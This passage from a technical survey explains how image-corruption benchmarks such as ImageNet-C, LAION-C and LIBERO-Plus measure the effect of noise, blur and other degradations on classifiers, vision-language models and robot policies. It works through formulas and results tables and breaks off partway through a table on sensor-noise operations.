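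CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to the small pictures of CIFAR-10, with weaker settings. σ for Gaussian noise runs from 0.04 to 0.10, λ for shot noise from 500 to 50, and p for impulse noise from 0.01 to 0.07. Severity 5 on CIFAR-10-C therefore lies between severities 1 and 2 on ImageNet-C for Gaussian and shot noise, and between 2 and 3 for impulse noise. Weaker noise makes sense for small pictures because a picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many pixels as one of 32 × 32, so averaging over the same part of the scene reduces independent noise by a further factor of seven. Because the settings differ, "severity 3" does not specify a noise level unless the dataset is named.

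### Corruption error and its relative form

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each network's errors by those of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. Write E(s, c) for the share of pictures a network gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

with both sums over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values of CE, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

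A network can have a low mCE just because it is more accurate on everything, including clean pictures. The relative corruption error instead compares the increases in error:

Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E_clean] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet,clean]

The relative mCE is the average of these values. The following invented error rates show how the two scores can disagree. They cover only two corruptions, and each error rate on corrupted images is an average over the five severities.

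| Invented example | Clean error | Error under noise | Error under blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference network | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| New network | 20% | 68% | 56% |

The new network's corruption errors are 68/80 = 85 per cent for noise and 56/70 = 80 per cent for blur, so its mCE is 82.5. It therefore makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images than the reference, whose mCE is 100. However, corruption raises its error by more than it raises the reference's: 48 points against 40 for noise, and 36 against 30 for blur. Both ratios are 120 per cent, so its relative mCE is 120.

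Dividing by AlexNet's errors also changes how much each corruption counts towards the mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich list average AlexNet errors ranging from 56.5 per cent for brightness to 92.3 per cent for impulse noise. One percentage point of error under brightness therefore affects the score 1.6 times as much as one under impulse noise.

### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

In ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich turned each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames with very small changes. The dataset tests whether a network's answer stays the same from one frame to the next, which accuracy does not capture. The ten kinds of change include Gaussian and shot noise, blur, brightness, rotation and a slow sideways shift.

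The flip probability is the share of frames in which the network's answer differs from its answer to the frame before:

FP = average over all sequences and all frames j ≥ 2 of 1[f(xⱼ) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁)]

The bracket equals 1 if the predictions differ and 0 if they agree. Noisy frames have no natural order, so the noise sequences compare each frame's prediction with the prediction for the clean first frame, f(x₁). A model's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and its mean flip rate is the average over the ten kinds of change.

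The flip rate can be computed without correct labels, but a network that assigns every image the same label has a flip rate of zero. The flip rate is therefore meaningful only alongside accuracy.

AlexNet's classification differed from its classification of the clean picture in 23.65 per cent of the frames with slight Gaussian noise. The rate for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015, was 59 per cent of AlexNet's, or about 14 per cent of frames. At 30 frames a second, that would be about four differing frames a second, averaged over all pictures. These would presumably cluster in pictures close to a decision boundary.

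### Results in 2019

All the networks in this table had trained on clean ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 | 46.9 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 | 43.2 |

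From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell by almost half and mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed and that the lower mCE mostly reflected higher overall accuracy. The larger networks in the last two rows improved on both mCE and relative mCE. The ranking of networks also depends on the measure, as VGG-19 had a worse mCE than ResNet-18 but a better flip rate.

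Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 had a corruption error of 80 per cent, which corresponds to an average error of about 71 per cent. Its accuracy fell from 76 per cent on clean pictures to about 29 per cent. ResNet-50's error rose by 47 percentage points and AlexNet's by 45. Relative corruption error varied widely among the 15 corruption types that make up the overall average. For ResNet-50, it was 62 for brightness and 146 for elastic stretching.

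The conclusion that robustness had not improved also depends on subtracting error rates. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), which applies the corruptions to three object-detection datasets, instead divides mean performance under corruption by clean performance. In the invented example, the reference keeps 42 per cent of its clean accuracy and the new network keeps 47.5 per cent, so the new network is more robust by this measure. The same reversal occurs with the published error rates of real networks. AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5 to about 21 per cent and ResNet-50's from 76 to about 39. AlexNet loses slightly fewer points, 35 against 37, but keeps only 37 per cent of its accuracy, while ResNet-50 keeps 51 per cent.

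Both calculations are correct, but subtraction makes accurate networks look worse and division makes them look better, because a network with few errors on clean images has more accuracy to lose. The safest approach is to report the clean and corrupted accuracies themselves.

These figures are out of date. *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the benchmark's instructions and results list, shows that other training methods lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 53.6 with almost no change in clean error. Models trained on web images have since reached much lower mCE, and the test no longer distinguishes well between the best of them.

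### A plant-disease classifier in 2026

Many networks in practical use are small and trained on a few thousand pictures of one subject, unlike the models at the top of the ImageNet-C list. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) describes one with about 290,000 adjustable weights, meant for cheap phones in rural Bangladesh. It sorts photographs of radish, potato and pointed gourd into 12 healthy and diseased classes. The photographs were taken with consumer smartphones under controlled lighting and against a plain background.

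Mandal and colleagues took the finished network and damaged its 1,870 test pictures in five ways, at five severities each. These are its accuracies under added noise:

| Noise severity | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.57% |
| 2 | 97.11% |
| 3 | 67.33% |
| 5 | 20.16% |

The network's correct answers fell from 1,862 to 377. Guessing among 12 equally common classes would be right about 8 per cent of the time. The network would have seemed robust in a test at severity 2 alone, because its accuracy fell late and steeply, as the formula for a linear score predicts.

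Changes in brightness were as harmful. Brightening the pictures reduced accuracy to 90.21 per cent at the first step and 23.85 per cent at the last, and darkening them reduced it to 23.21 per cent at the last step. JPEG compression and blur did much less harm. Even at the strongest setting, accuracy was 67.81 per cent with JPEG compression and 64.06 per cent with blur.

Mandal and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training images, which contained neither strong noise nor large changes in exposure. This is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining the network with noise. In a separate comparison, removing data augmentation raised clean accuracy from 99.04 to 99.20 per cent. The difference is not much larger than the variation between training runs, but it illustrates why a developer who relies on a clean test set has little reason to include noise in training. They kept the augmentation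 because they expected field photographs to vary more than their test set.

The paper uses its own severity scale, so these percentages are not comparable with ImageNet-C scores. They come from one network and one dataset, but they show that a network can have a test accuracy above 99 per cent and still fail almost completely on the same leaves when noise is added.

### Segmentation and more realistic noise

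Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the area where the predicted and true regions overlap is divided by the total area they cover, and the results are averaged over classes. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Kamann and Rother, 2019) tested networks on almost 400,000 corrupted images. Kamann and Rother took most of the corruptions from ImageNet-C, but added three of their own because they thought its realism "rather lacking".

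Kamann and Rother tested networks with a noise model that works in linear colour values, which are proportional to light, and makes dark pixels noisier than bright ones. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, GSCNN had the best score on clean images, but it fell from 80.9 to 5.5 under Gaussian noise and to 29.7 under the new noise model. A version of DeepLabv3+ fell from 78.6 to 14.9 under Gaussian noise and to 50.2 under the new model. Realistic lens blur, simulated with an optical design program, hardly affected either network, while the defocus blur from ImageNet-C lowered each network's score by about 20 points.

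Kamann and Rother did not match the strengths of the two kinds of noise, so the gap could come from the amount of noise as easily as from its structure. It therefore does not prove that ImageNet-C exaggerates the danger. The large difference between two networks with similar clean scores is firmer evidence, because both were tested on the same images.

### Corruptions that depend on distance

The fog in ImageNet-C covers near and far objects alike. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use the distance to each point of the scene to make such effects more realistic. Their fog formula is

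I = R·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

where R is the clean pixel, A is the colour of the fog, d is the distance and β sets the thickness. A nearby chair stays sharp while the far wall fades. Distance also decides which objects go out of focus and how far each one smears when the camera moves. For datasets without distance measurements, such as ImageNet, a second network estimates them from the photograph.

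3D Common Corruptions contains 20 corruptions. A few of these, including two noise models, do not use scene depth. The low-light model darkens the picture and then adds both Poisson and Gaussian noise. The ISO model keeps the photon noise fixed while increasing the electronic noise. Both are closer to the physics of a sensor than any single ImageNet-C corruption.

To check realism, Kar and colleagues compared their focus effects with those of Adobe After Effects, a commercial image-processing program, on 200 pictures. A network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80. Software produced both versions, however, so the result doesn't show that either matches a real photograph. On ImageNet, networks ranked in broadly the same order under the new corruptions as under the old ones. One exception was a method that trains with specially generated noise, which had beaten AugMix on ImageNet-C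 but did about equally well on the distance-based set.

### Satellite and aerial pictures

*REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to satellite and aerial images. It covers six tasks and 12 corruptions, including haze, cloud, missing strips of data, Gaussian noise and impulse noise, each at five severities. It scores a model by the drop from its clean performance to its average corrupted performance, without comparing that drop to a reference network's.

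In scene classification, the effect of Gaussian noise varied enormously between models:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Gaussian noise | Haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVSA | 84.6% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| SatMAE | 72.1% | 71.3% | 28.3% |
| GeoRSCLIP (large) | 97.4% | 95.7% | 96.0% |

RVSA and SatMAE were pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, while GeoRSCLIP was pretrained to match images with written descriptions. Li and colleagues suggest that filling in pixels makes a model sensitive to local detail, while matching descriptions favours general content. SatMAE doesn't fit this explanation well, because noise barely affected it. Its collapse in haze suggests that it depends more on coarse patterns, though Li and colleagues did not test this. The models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

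Sensitivity to noise also depends on the task. RVSA lost 52 points to Gaussian noise in scene classification, 21 in segmentation and 8 in object detection. The tasks differ in their images, metrics and added layers, so these losses are not strictly comparable, but a model's result on one task is a poor predictor of its result on another.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the design

The main strength of computed corruptions is that the clean and corrupted images show the same object from the same angle, with the same label, so the corruption alone explains any difference in accuracy. A second photograph taken at dusk would differ in shadows and colours as well as brightness, and might show a different object. Computed tests also cost little, and every laboratory can test on the same images by using a shared set of files.

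A sensor, however, adds noise before demosaicking, smoothing and the tone curve, whereas ImageNet-C adds it to the finished picture. Its noise is therefore independent between neighbouring pixels, but noise in a real photograph forms soft blotches. ImageNet-C's shot noise is also strongest in the highlights, where a viewer of real photographs would least expect it. The standard deviation is √(x/λ), so a white value (x = 1) is about 3.2 times as noisy as a dark one (x = 0.1). Albumentations offers a shot-noise function that converts the picture to linear light with an exponent of 2.2, draws the photon counts there and converts back. For small noise, this makes the dark value about 1.3 times as noisy as the white one.

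File storage further alters the noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files and noted that every noisy picture is therefore also slightly compressed. JPEG rounds fine patterns more coarsely than broad ones, so it weakens some of the noise and makes the noise in neighbouring pixels dependent on each other. The ImageNet-P sequences have the same problem because they are stored as compressed video.

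The benchmark's instructions nevertheless recommend using the stored files rather than recomputing the corruptions, so that everyone tests on identical images. This choice may affect results considerably. Yin and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 44.9 per cent under Gaussian noise for an ordinary network with 76.2 per cent clean accuracy, while the 2019 figures imply about 29 per cent for a ResNet-50 with nearly the same clean accuracy. Storage may explain the gap, but so may differences in cropping or training. Recomputing the noise seems harmless with smaller images, since Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, got the same results with noise they generated themselves as with the released CIFAR-10-C files.

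The severity scale is harder to defend. Its steps don't correspond to any lighting level, exposure time or camera setting, and researchers have adjusted it as needed. Kamann and Rother counted only the first three severities for noise and all five for most other corruptions, a practice that *Global Average Feature Augmentation for Robust Semantic Segmentation with Transformers* (2024) calls standard on Cityscapes. Cohen and Gilmore extended the scale to nine steps because no released set covered the full range from clean pictures to pure noise for every dataset they used. Kar and colleagues matched their severities to ImageNet-C by structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look. This makes the two sets comparable on average, but it also carries over whatever was arbitrary in the original steps.

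A plot of accuracy against σ, or against photon count, would avoid most of this trouble. A user could then find a particular camera's noise level on the horizontal axis, which is impossible with an average over five severities.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested whether scores on computed corruptions predict scores on real photographs. They evaluated segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes on both computed corruptions and real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They used severity 3 for the computed corruptions because they considered 1 too weak and 5 too strong. Across networks, the average score on the computed corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with the score on the real scenes.

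That correlation is good enough for a rough ranking of networks, but it can't be used to tell how many points a network will lose in use. The individual results were uneven. Computed snow had a correlation of 0.867 with real snow, but real fog correlated less with computed fog (0.349) than with computed frost (0.680). Computed brightness had a correlation of only 0.270 with real night scenes, unsurprisingly, since the ImageNet-C code makes pictures brighter. Night photographs usually contain sensor noise, but Agnihotri and colleagues compared them with the brightness corruption and not with Gaussian, shot or impulse noise. Their correlation of 0.759 is therefore not evidence that the noise corruptions are realistic. Testing that requires a comparison with pictures from real cameras in low light.

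## Tests of models trained on web images, and comparison with people

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C to test networks on degradations missing from their training images, as they were for networks trained only on ImageNet. Many later models were trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images collected from the internet with little filtering, and some of those images are bound to be grainy, blurred or heavily compressed. A high ImageNet-C score may then mean only that the model was trained on similar corruptions.

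*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) concludes that ImageNet-C no longer tests unfamiliar input for models trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, or on similar collections. The best known of these models is CLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions and which many later systems use to process images. The paper offers a replacement test that uses stranger distortions.

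### How familiar noise is to these models

Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and compression artefacts. This shows that LAION contains such pictures, but not that they are common. In a collection of 400 million pictures, 10,000 noisy ones would be easy to find but would make up only 0.0025 per cent of the total.

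On a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes, the models' scores levelled off and differed little from one another, while their scores on the new test set varied widely. Either familiarity with these distortions or a real improvement in handling unfamiliar input would produce this plateau.

The last piece of evidence is a distance between collections of pictures, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A CLIP network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its features. The FID compares the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these features in two collections:

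FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two collections with the same mean and covariance have a distance of zero. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for the new set. Both figures pool all the corruptions in a set, so a mild change in brightness counts alongside strong noise. They also include any difference between ImageNet and LAION photographs that exists before anyone adds a corruption. ImageNet-C as a whole is therefore closer to web pictures than the new set is, but the distances say nothing about noise in particular.

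### Six artificial distortions

The new test set, LAION-C, contains 131,040 pictures. Li and colleagues took 273 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 classes, such as dog, boat and chair, and applied six distortions to every photograph, each at five strengths.

| Distortion | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a piece of another photograph of similar average colour |
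| Glitched | Shifts random rectangles sideways and moves the colour channels apart |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short coloured line segments |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and similar figures |
| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14 × 14 grid |

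None of the six distortions in LAION-C is sensor noise, and no ordinary camera produces any of them. LAION-C can show how a model handles unusual images in general, but a good score is only indirect evidence of how the model would handle a dark, grainy photograph.

Some distortions in LAION-C lower scores by removing most of the object, as well as by being unfamiliar. Li and colleagues set the distortion strengths so that accuracy would range from nearly perfect to chance. They estimate that stickers hide 66 per cent of the object at the lowest strength and 92 per cent at the highest.

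The two test sets rank models more similarly than the argument about familiarity would suggest. Across 40 models with at least 60 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-C, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, so about 83 per cent of pairs of models were in the same order on both. If ImageNet-C scores reflected only earlier exposure to noise and blur, they should be a poor guide to performance on mosaics and stickers.

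### Models compared with people

Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 university students. The students sat in a dark cabin at a fixed distance from the screen. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student classified 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so about six students judged each distortion.

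The table gives average accuracy over the five strengths. "Best model" is the highest score among the 16 image models with published results for each distortion.

| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Glitched | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
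| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |

The best models roughly matched the best person on the first three distortions and did much better on the others. In a 2018 comparison, by contrast, people did much better than networks on degraded pictures. Overall, the best model averaged 67.5 per cent, the best people 55.2 and the average person 47.0. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9 per cent. The 2024 versions of two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1 and 50.2 per cent.

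Comparing the best model with the best person favours the models, because the best model is chosen from many and the best person from about six. The average person is a fairer reference. One model, EVA02-L, beat the average person on all six distortions, so the main result doesn't depend on choosing a different model for each distortion. The time limit may still have lowered people's scores on pictures that need careful study.

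Web training alone does not explain the models' success. A medium-sized network pre-trained on two billion LAION images scored 36.4 per cent, while one of the same class trained on the much smaller ImageNet-21k scored 47.1 per cent. The second network also splits images into smaller patches, which may account for some of the difference.

Models and people also made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

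κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pictures on which both were right or both were wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. If a person and a model were each right 60 per cent of the time, they would agree on 52 per cent of pictures by chance, and a κ of 0.4 would mean that they agreed on about 71 per cent. In the experiment, κ between models and people reached only about 0.4. Each student saw different pictures, so there is no κ between two people to compare this with, and we cannot tell how much of the disagreement is peculiar to machines.

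Li and colleagues suspect that when stickers covered an object, the models used the bits of background still visible around it. This would explain how a model can name an object that is almost completely covered. A high score therefore may not mean that a model recognizes objects reliably, since the same object could appear against another background.

The models sometimes made mistakes in which they described things that were not there. Given a chair under the mildest mosaic, Gemini 1.5 Pro described a fruit, possibly an apple. GPT-4o classified a fruit as a butterfly because it found butterflies among the mosaic's tiles.

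### What exposure to a distortion does

To check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large LAION-trained network on more than 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions. Accuracy rose from 24.6 to 67.4 per cent on stickers, the hardest type, and from 51.2 to 93.6 per cent on vertical lines. Accuracy on clean pictures fell slightly, from 99.8 to 99.2 per cent.

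The size of the gain on stickers is uncertain because the paper's overall figures do not match its separate results for the five strengths, which average about 45 per cent before fine-tuning and 61 per cent after it. Both sets of figures show a large improvement.

The experiment supports one part of the argument about web training, that models handle a distortion much better after training on it. But this training was concentrated on the test distortions, and the images had correct class labels. In a web collection, noisy images are an unknown and perhaps tiny share, and their captions may describe the object loosely or not at all. A model could be trained on many of them and still learn little about noise.

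### Noise still reduces CLIP's accuracy

If familiarity with noise were enough to protect a model, noise should do CLIP little harm. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) provide a check in *SWORDBENCH*, a paper mainly about removing unwanted information from image features. They left CLIP's weights unchanged, trained a small classifier on its features for ten ImageNet classes, and measured the effect of 19 corruptions at five severities.

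Accuracy fell visibly under Gaussian noise from severity 3 (σ = 0.18) and under shot noise from severity 4. These levels are strong but ordinary in tests. Zaigrajew and colleagues left only severity 5 out of their later experiments, because it often hides the object.

They also examined SigLIP, which was trained on captioned web images, and DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions. Gaussian and shot noise were the only two of the 19 corruptions that consistently reduced accuracy across the models, so training on web images has clearly not eliminated sensitivity to noise.

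The task is easy because it has only ten classes. A model that must separate 1,000 classes has smaller margins, so it would probably start to lose accuracy at weaker noise. However, some of the loss may come from the small classifier rather than from CLIP itself.

A further experiment shows how noise affects the features. Zaigrajew and colleagues looked for a single direction v in SigLIP's features that distinguishes noisy pictures from clean ones. They then removed that direction from the features h of each noisy picture:

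h′ = h − (v·h)v

Most of their methods detected shot noise almost perfectly. To see whether removal helped, they calculated the share of the lost accuracy that remained:

remaining loss = (A_clean − A_removed) / (A_clean − A_noisy)

where each A is an accuracy. A value of 0 means full recovery and 1 means none. The best method for shot noise reached only 0.93, so it recovered about 7 per cent of the loss, and some methods made accuracy worse. Noise therefore leaves an obvious mark in the features and also disturbs them in ways that removing the mark does not repair. A model can register that a picture is noisy and still misclassify it.

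### Vision-language models and the value of the picture

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and returns a written answer. It usually combines an image network, often CLIP or a similar model, with a large language model. Its accuracy on noisy images can overstate how well it recognizes what they show, because the language model can guess many answers from the question alone.

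*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) tested a version of the open model LLaVA built on CLIP on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. Noise at severity 5 reduced its accuracy from 61.9 to 57.4 per cent. The accuracy of a version trained with an additional denoising task fell from 63.5 to 60.4 per cent. The first version's loss of 4.5 points seems small, given that this severity harmed CLIP most in the classification test. But without the model's score when it receives no picture, it is hard to say how much of its visual ability the model retained.

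In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected GLM-5.3, a language model that cannot process pictures by itself, to another model's image network through a small trained adapter. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with pictures, the combined model scored 62.9 per cent with the pictures and 41.9 per cent without them, a difference of 21.0 points.

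Moderate noise caused no clear overall loss. To study severe noise, Lee and colleagues chose the level on 180 questions and measured its effect on the other 1,550, so that a lucky choice could not inflate the result. Noise with σ = 1.0 reduced accuracy by 21.4 points, almost exactly the amount that the pictures had added. The model still answered roughly 41 per cent of the questions correctly, so by the usual calculation it kept two-thirds of its accuracy, even though the pictures no longer helped it.

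The newest models in these tests appear in Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, from October 2026. They asked ten commercially hosted models about computer-generated scenes that test geometry, spatial relations and simple physics. They then rendered the same scenes with three levels of Gaussian noise and repeated the questions. These are five of the ten results:

| Model | Clean | σ = 15 | σ = 25 | σ = 40 |
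|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.1% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.4% | 59.9% | 58.6% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 50.9% | 51.0% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.2% | 39.3% | 40.1% | 39.1% |
| Inkling | 38.7% | 36.8% | 35.7% | 34.4% |

Of the ten models, Claude Opus 5 lost the most accuracy, 6.1 points, although it was the second most accurate on clean scenes. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate on clean scenes, lost almost none. As with the older classifiers, accuracy on clean scenes therefore did not predict resistance to noise.

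These small losses need the same correction for guessing. Jawaid and colleagues also report scores adjusted for a program that always gives the most common answer to each type of question. The raw and adjusted scores imply that such a program would get about 37 per cent right. If that figure also holds for the noise test, Claude Opus 5 lost about a quarter of its advantage over that program. Inkling had almost no advantage to begin with, so its result is weak evidence about its sensitivity to noise.

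The noise was also fairly mild. If σ is on the usual 255-step scale, the strongest level is about 0.16 of full scale, slightly below the severity at which CLIP's losses became visible. Rendered scenes may be easier too, since a network can average the noise over large areas of one colour. The test is good evidence that moderate independent noise does not severely impair current models on simple scenes, but it does not show how they handle stronger noise or real low-light photographs.

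### Changed answers and misplaced confidence

A fall in accuracy is less dangerous if the model also becomes less certain, because a system can then ask a person or take another picture. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) examined both accuracy and certainty in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, using a test set called Bench-C. To build it, they gave three small models 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing collections, with the images corrupted in 19 ways at five severities. They kept 849 questions that were varied in content and for which the models' answers tended to change under corruption. Bench-C therefore exaggerates how often corruption changes a model's answer, but it is useful for studying what happens when it does.

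Sui and colleagues then tested 13 open models. Averaged over all the models and corruptions, the answers divided as follows:

| | Right on the corrupted picture | Wrong on the corrupted picture |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the clean picture | 39.9% | 12.0% |
| Wrong on the clean picture | 4.8% | 43.2% |

Corrupting the images reduced the models' accuracy by 7.2 points, from about 52 to 45 per cent. The models lost 23 per cent of the answers they had originally got right, but the net fall was smaller because some wrong answers became right. Sui and colleagues attribute many of these gains to unstable answers rather than better recognition. As severity increased, originally wrong answers moved further towards the correct option on average, but damage to originally right answers grew faster. Blur did the most damage of the five families of corruption.

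Qwen2.5-VL was the most accurate model on clean pictures, at 66.7 per cent, but its accuracy also fell the most on corrupted ones, by 11.5 points to about 55 per cent. Falcon2's accuracy fell by only 4.0 points, from 44.1 per cent to about 40, so Qwen2.5-VL was still more accurate on corrupted pictures.

To study certainty, Sui and colleagues converted each model's scores for the answer options into probabilities. They measured the mismatch between confidence and correctness as

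C = |r − p_max|

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p_max is the probability of the chosen option. If a model gives a right answer with probability 0.7, C is 0.3. If noise then leads it to choose a wrong answer with probability 0.9, C rises to 0.9. Their overall score penalises this case twice, for the greater mismatch and for the greater certainty.

They identify two kinds of failure that accuracy can hide or fail to distinguish. In silent degradation, the answer stays right but its probability falls. In overconfident failure, a right answer becomes wrong while the model's confidence rises. Silent degradation was slight on average, since C rose by only 0.019 for answers that stayed right.

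Answers that went from right to wrong are more worrying. Their average C rose by 0.679. For these answers, the rise equals the probability of the new wrong answer minus the probability previously given to all the wrong options, so the new wrong answers had an average probability of at least 0.679. The models usually gave their new answers a slightly lower probability than their old ones, but it was still high. Sui and colleagues warn that these probabilities are not calibrated, meaning that answers given 70 per cent need not be right 70 per cent of the time, which is another reason not to rely on them to warn of failure. The published averages combine noise with the other corruptions, so the figure for noise alone could be higher or lower.

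Small devices often use compressed models. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) tested two of them: a version of Qwen2.5-VL with seven billion weights stored in four bits each, and SmolVLM2, with 500 million weights. Erol tested Gaussian blur, but not noise, on 100 pictures that both models had handled correctly. Each model got three of the blurred pictures wrong. The uncompressed version of Qwen2.5-VL lost no accuracy on the same pictures, but a difference of three pictures in 100 is weak evidence that compression caused the errors.

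Erol's other results come from undegraded pictures. GPT-4o sorted a sample of wrong answers into types from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, without seeing the picture. The main types were missed objects, wrong attributes, and answers that were plausible for the scene but unrelated to the picture. On VQAv2, a set of everyday questions about photographs, wrong attributes were the most common of the three for both models. Plausible but unrelated answers, which are particularly hard for a user to notice, made up 20 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL and 4 per cent for SmolVLM2.

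Qwen2.5-VL's confidence did not help identify its errors, even on images without added noise or blur. The model answered 55.6 per cent of 2,000 VQAv2 questions correctly, but its average confidence was 0.999 and no answer scored below 0.9. A device that accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 would therefore have accepted all 2,000, including nearly 900 wrong ones.

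## Models trained on clean simulated images and tested under noise

A robot policy, the program that chooses a robot's movements, has to make many good decisions in a row. If a task takes 30 decisions and a single error ruins it, a policy that is right 99 per cent of the time succeeds in only 74 per cent of its attempts. This estimate is pessimistic because policies can often recover from a poor movement.

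Simulators are convenient for measuring a model's sensitivity to noise because they render clean images. A researcher can add a chosen degradation to an otherwise identical scene and count how many more attempts fail. The largest body of such evidence concerns robot arms. Simulated telescope images, where the exposure time determines the noise, are a useful comparison.

### The LIBERO-Plus test

LIBERO is a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate or closing a drawer. The tasks are in four groups of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. By 2025, several vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, succeeded in more than 95 per cent of attempts. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, examined how often such policies still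 succeed when the scene or the picture changes.

The benchmark varies seven things: the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the layout of the objects, and "sensor noise". This gave 14,000 candidate tasks. Tasks that all or most of the trial policies solved were discarded, and the rest were balanced. The final benchmark has 10,030 tasks, of which 1,601 are in the noise category.

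The policies had learned LIBERO from clean simulated demonstrations, which pair camera images with the correct movements, but most had already been trained on other material. OpenVLA, for example, had first learned from more than 970,000 recordings of robots. The test therefore measures the effect of using clean simulated images in the last stage of training, and is weaker evidence about models that have never seen a real photograph.

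The before-and-after figures in the paper apparently come from the candidate tasks, so this table gives the scores on the final benchmark as well:

| Policy | Original tasks | Noise, candidate tasks | Noise, final benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 19.3% | 15.2% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 25.3% | 21.2% |
| NORA | 87.9% | 17.6% | 12.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 51.4% | 49.9% |
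| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 76.7% | 75.8% |
| pi-0 | 94.2% | 79.4% | 79.0% |
| pi-0-FAST | 85.5% | 75.8% | 74.4% |

UniVLA and pi-0 differ by one point on the original tasks and by 54 points under noise. The policy whose score fell least under noise, pi-0-FAST, had one of the lower scores on the original tasks. Averaged over all ten policies in the study, noise lowered scores by about 40 points. A new viewpoint (62) and a new starting position (60) lowered them more, and the other four changes lowered them less.

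Fei and colleagues removed tasks that nearly every policy could solve, so OpenVLA-OFT's success rate of 75.8 per cent is for a deliberately harder set. The model would probably succeed more often on a random sample of tasks degraded in the same way.

### What "sensor noise" contains

The main text of Fei and colleagues describes the noise category as photometric distortions, "e.g., jitter, Gaussian blur". The supplement to *LIBERO-Plus* has the full list, which consists of five operations:

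| Operation | What it imitates | Weakest setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | Camera moving during the exposure | Radius 5, spread 2 | Radius 35, spread 20 |
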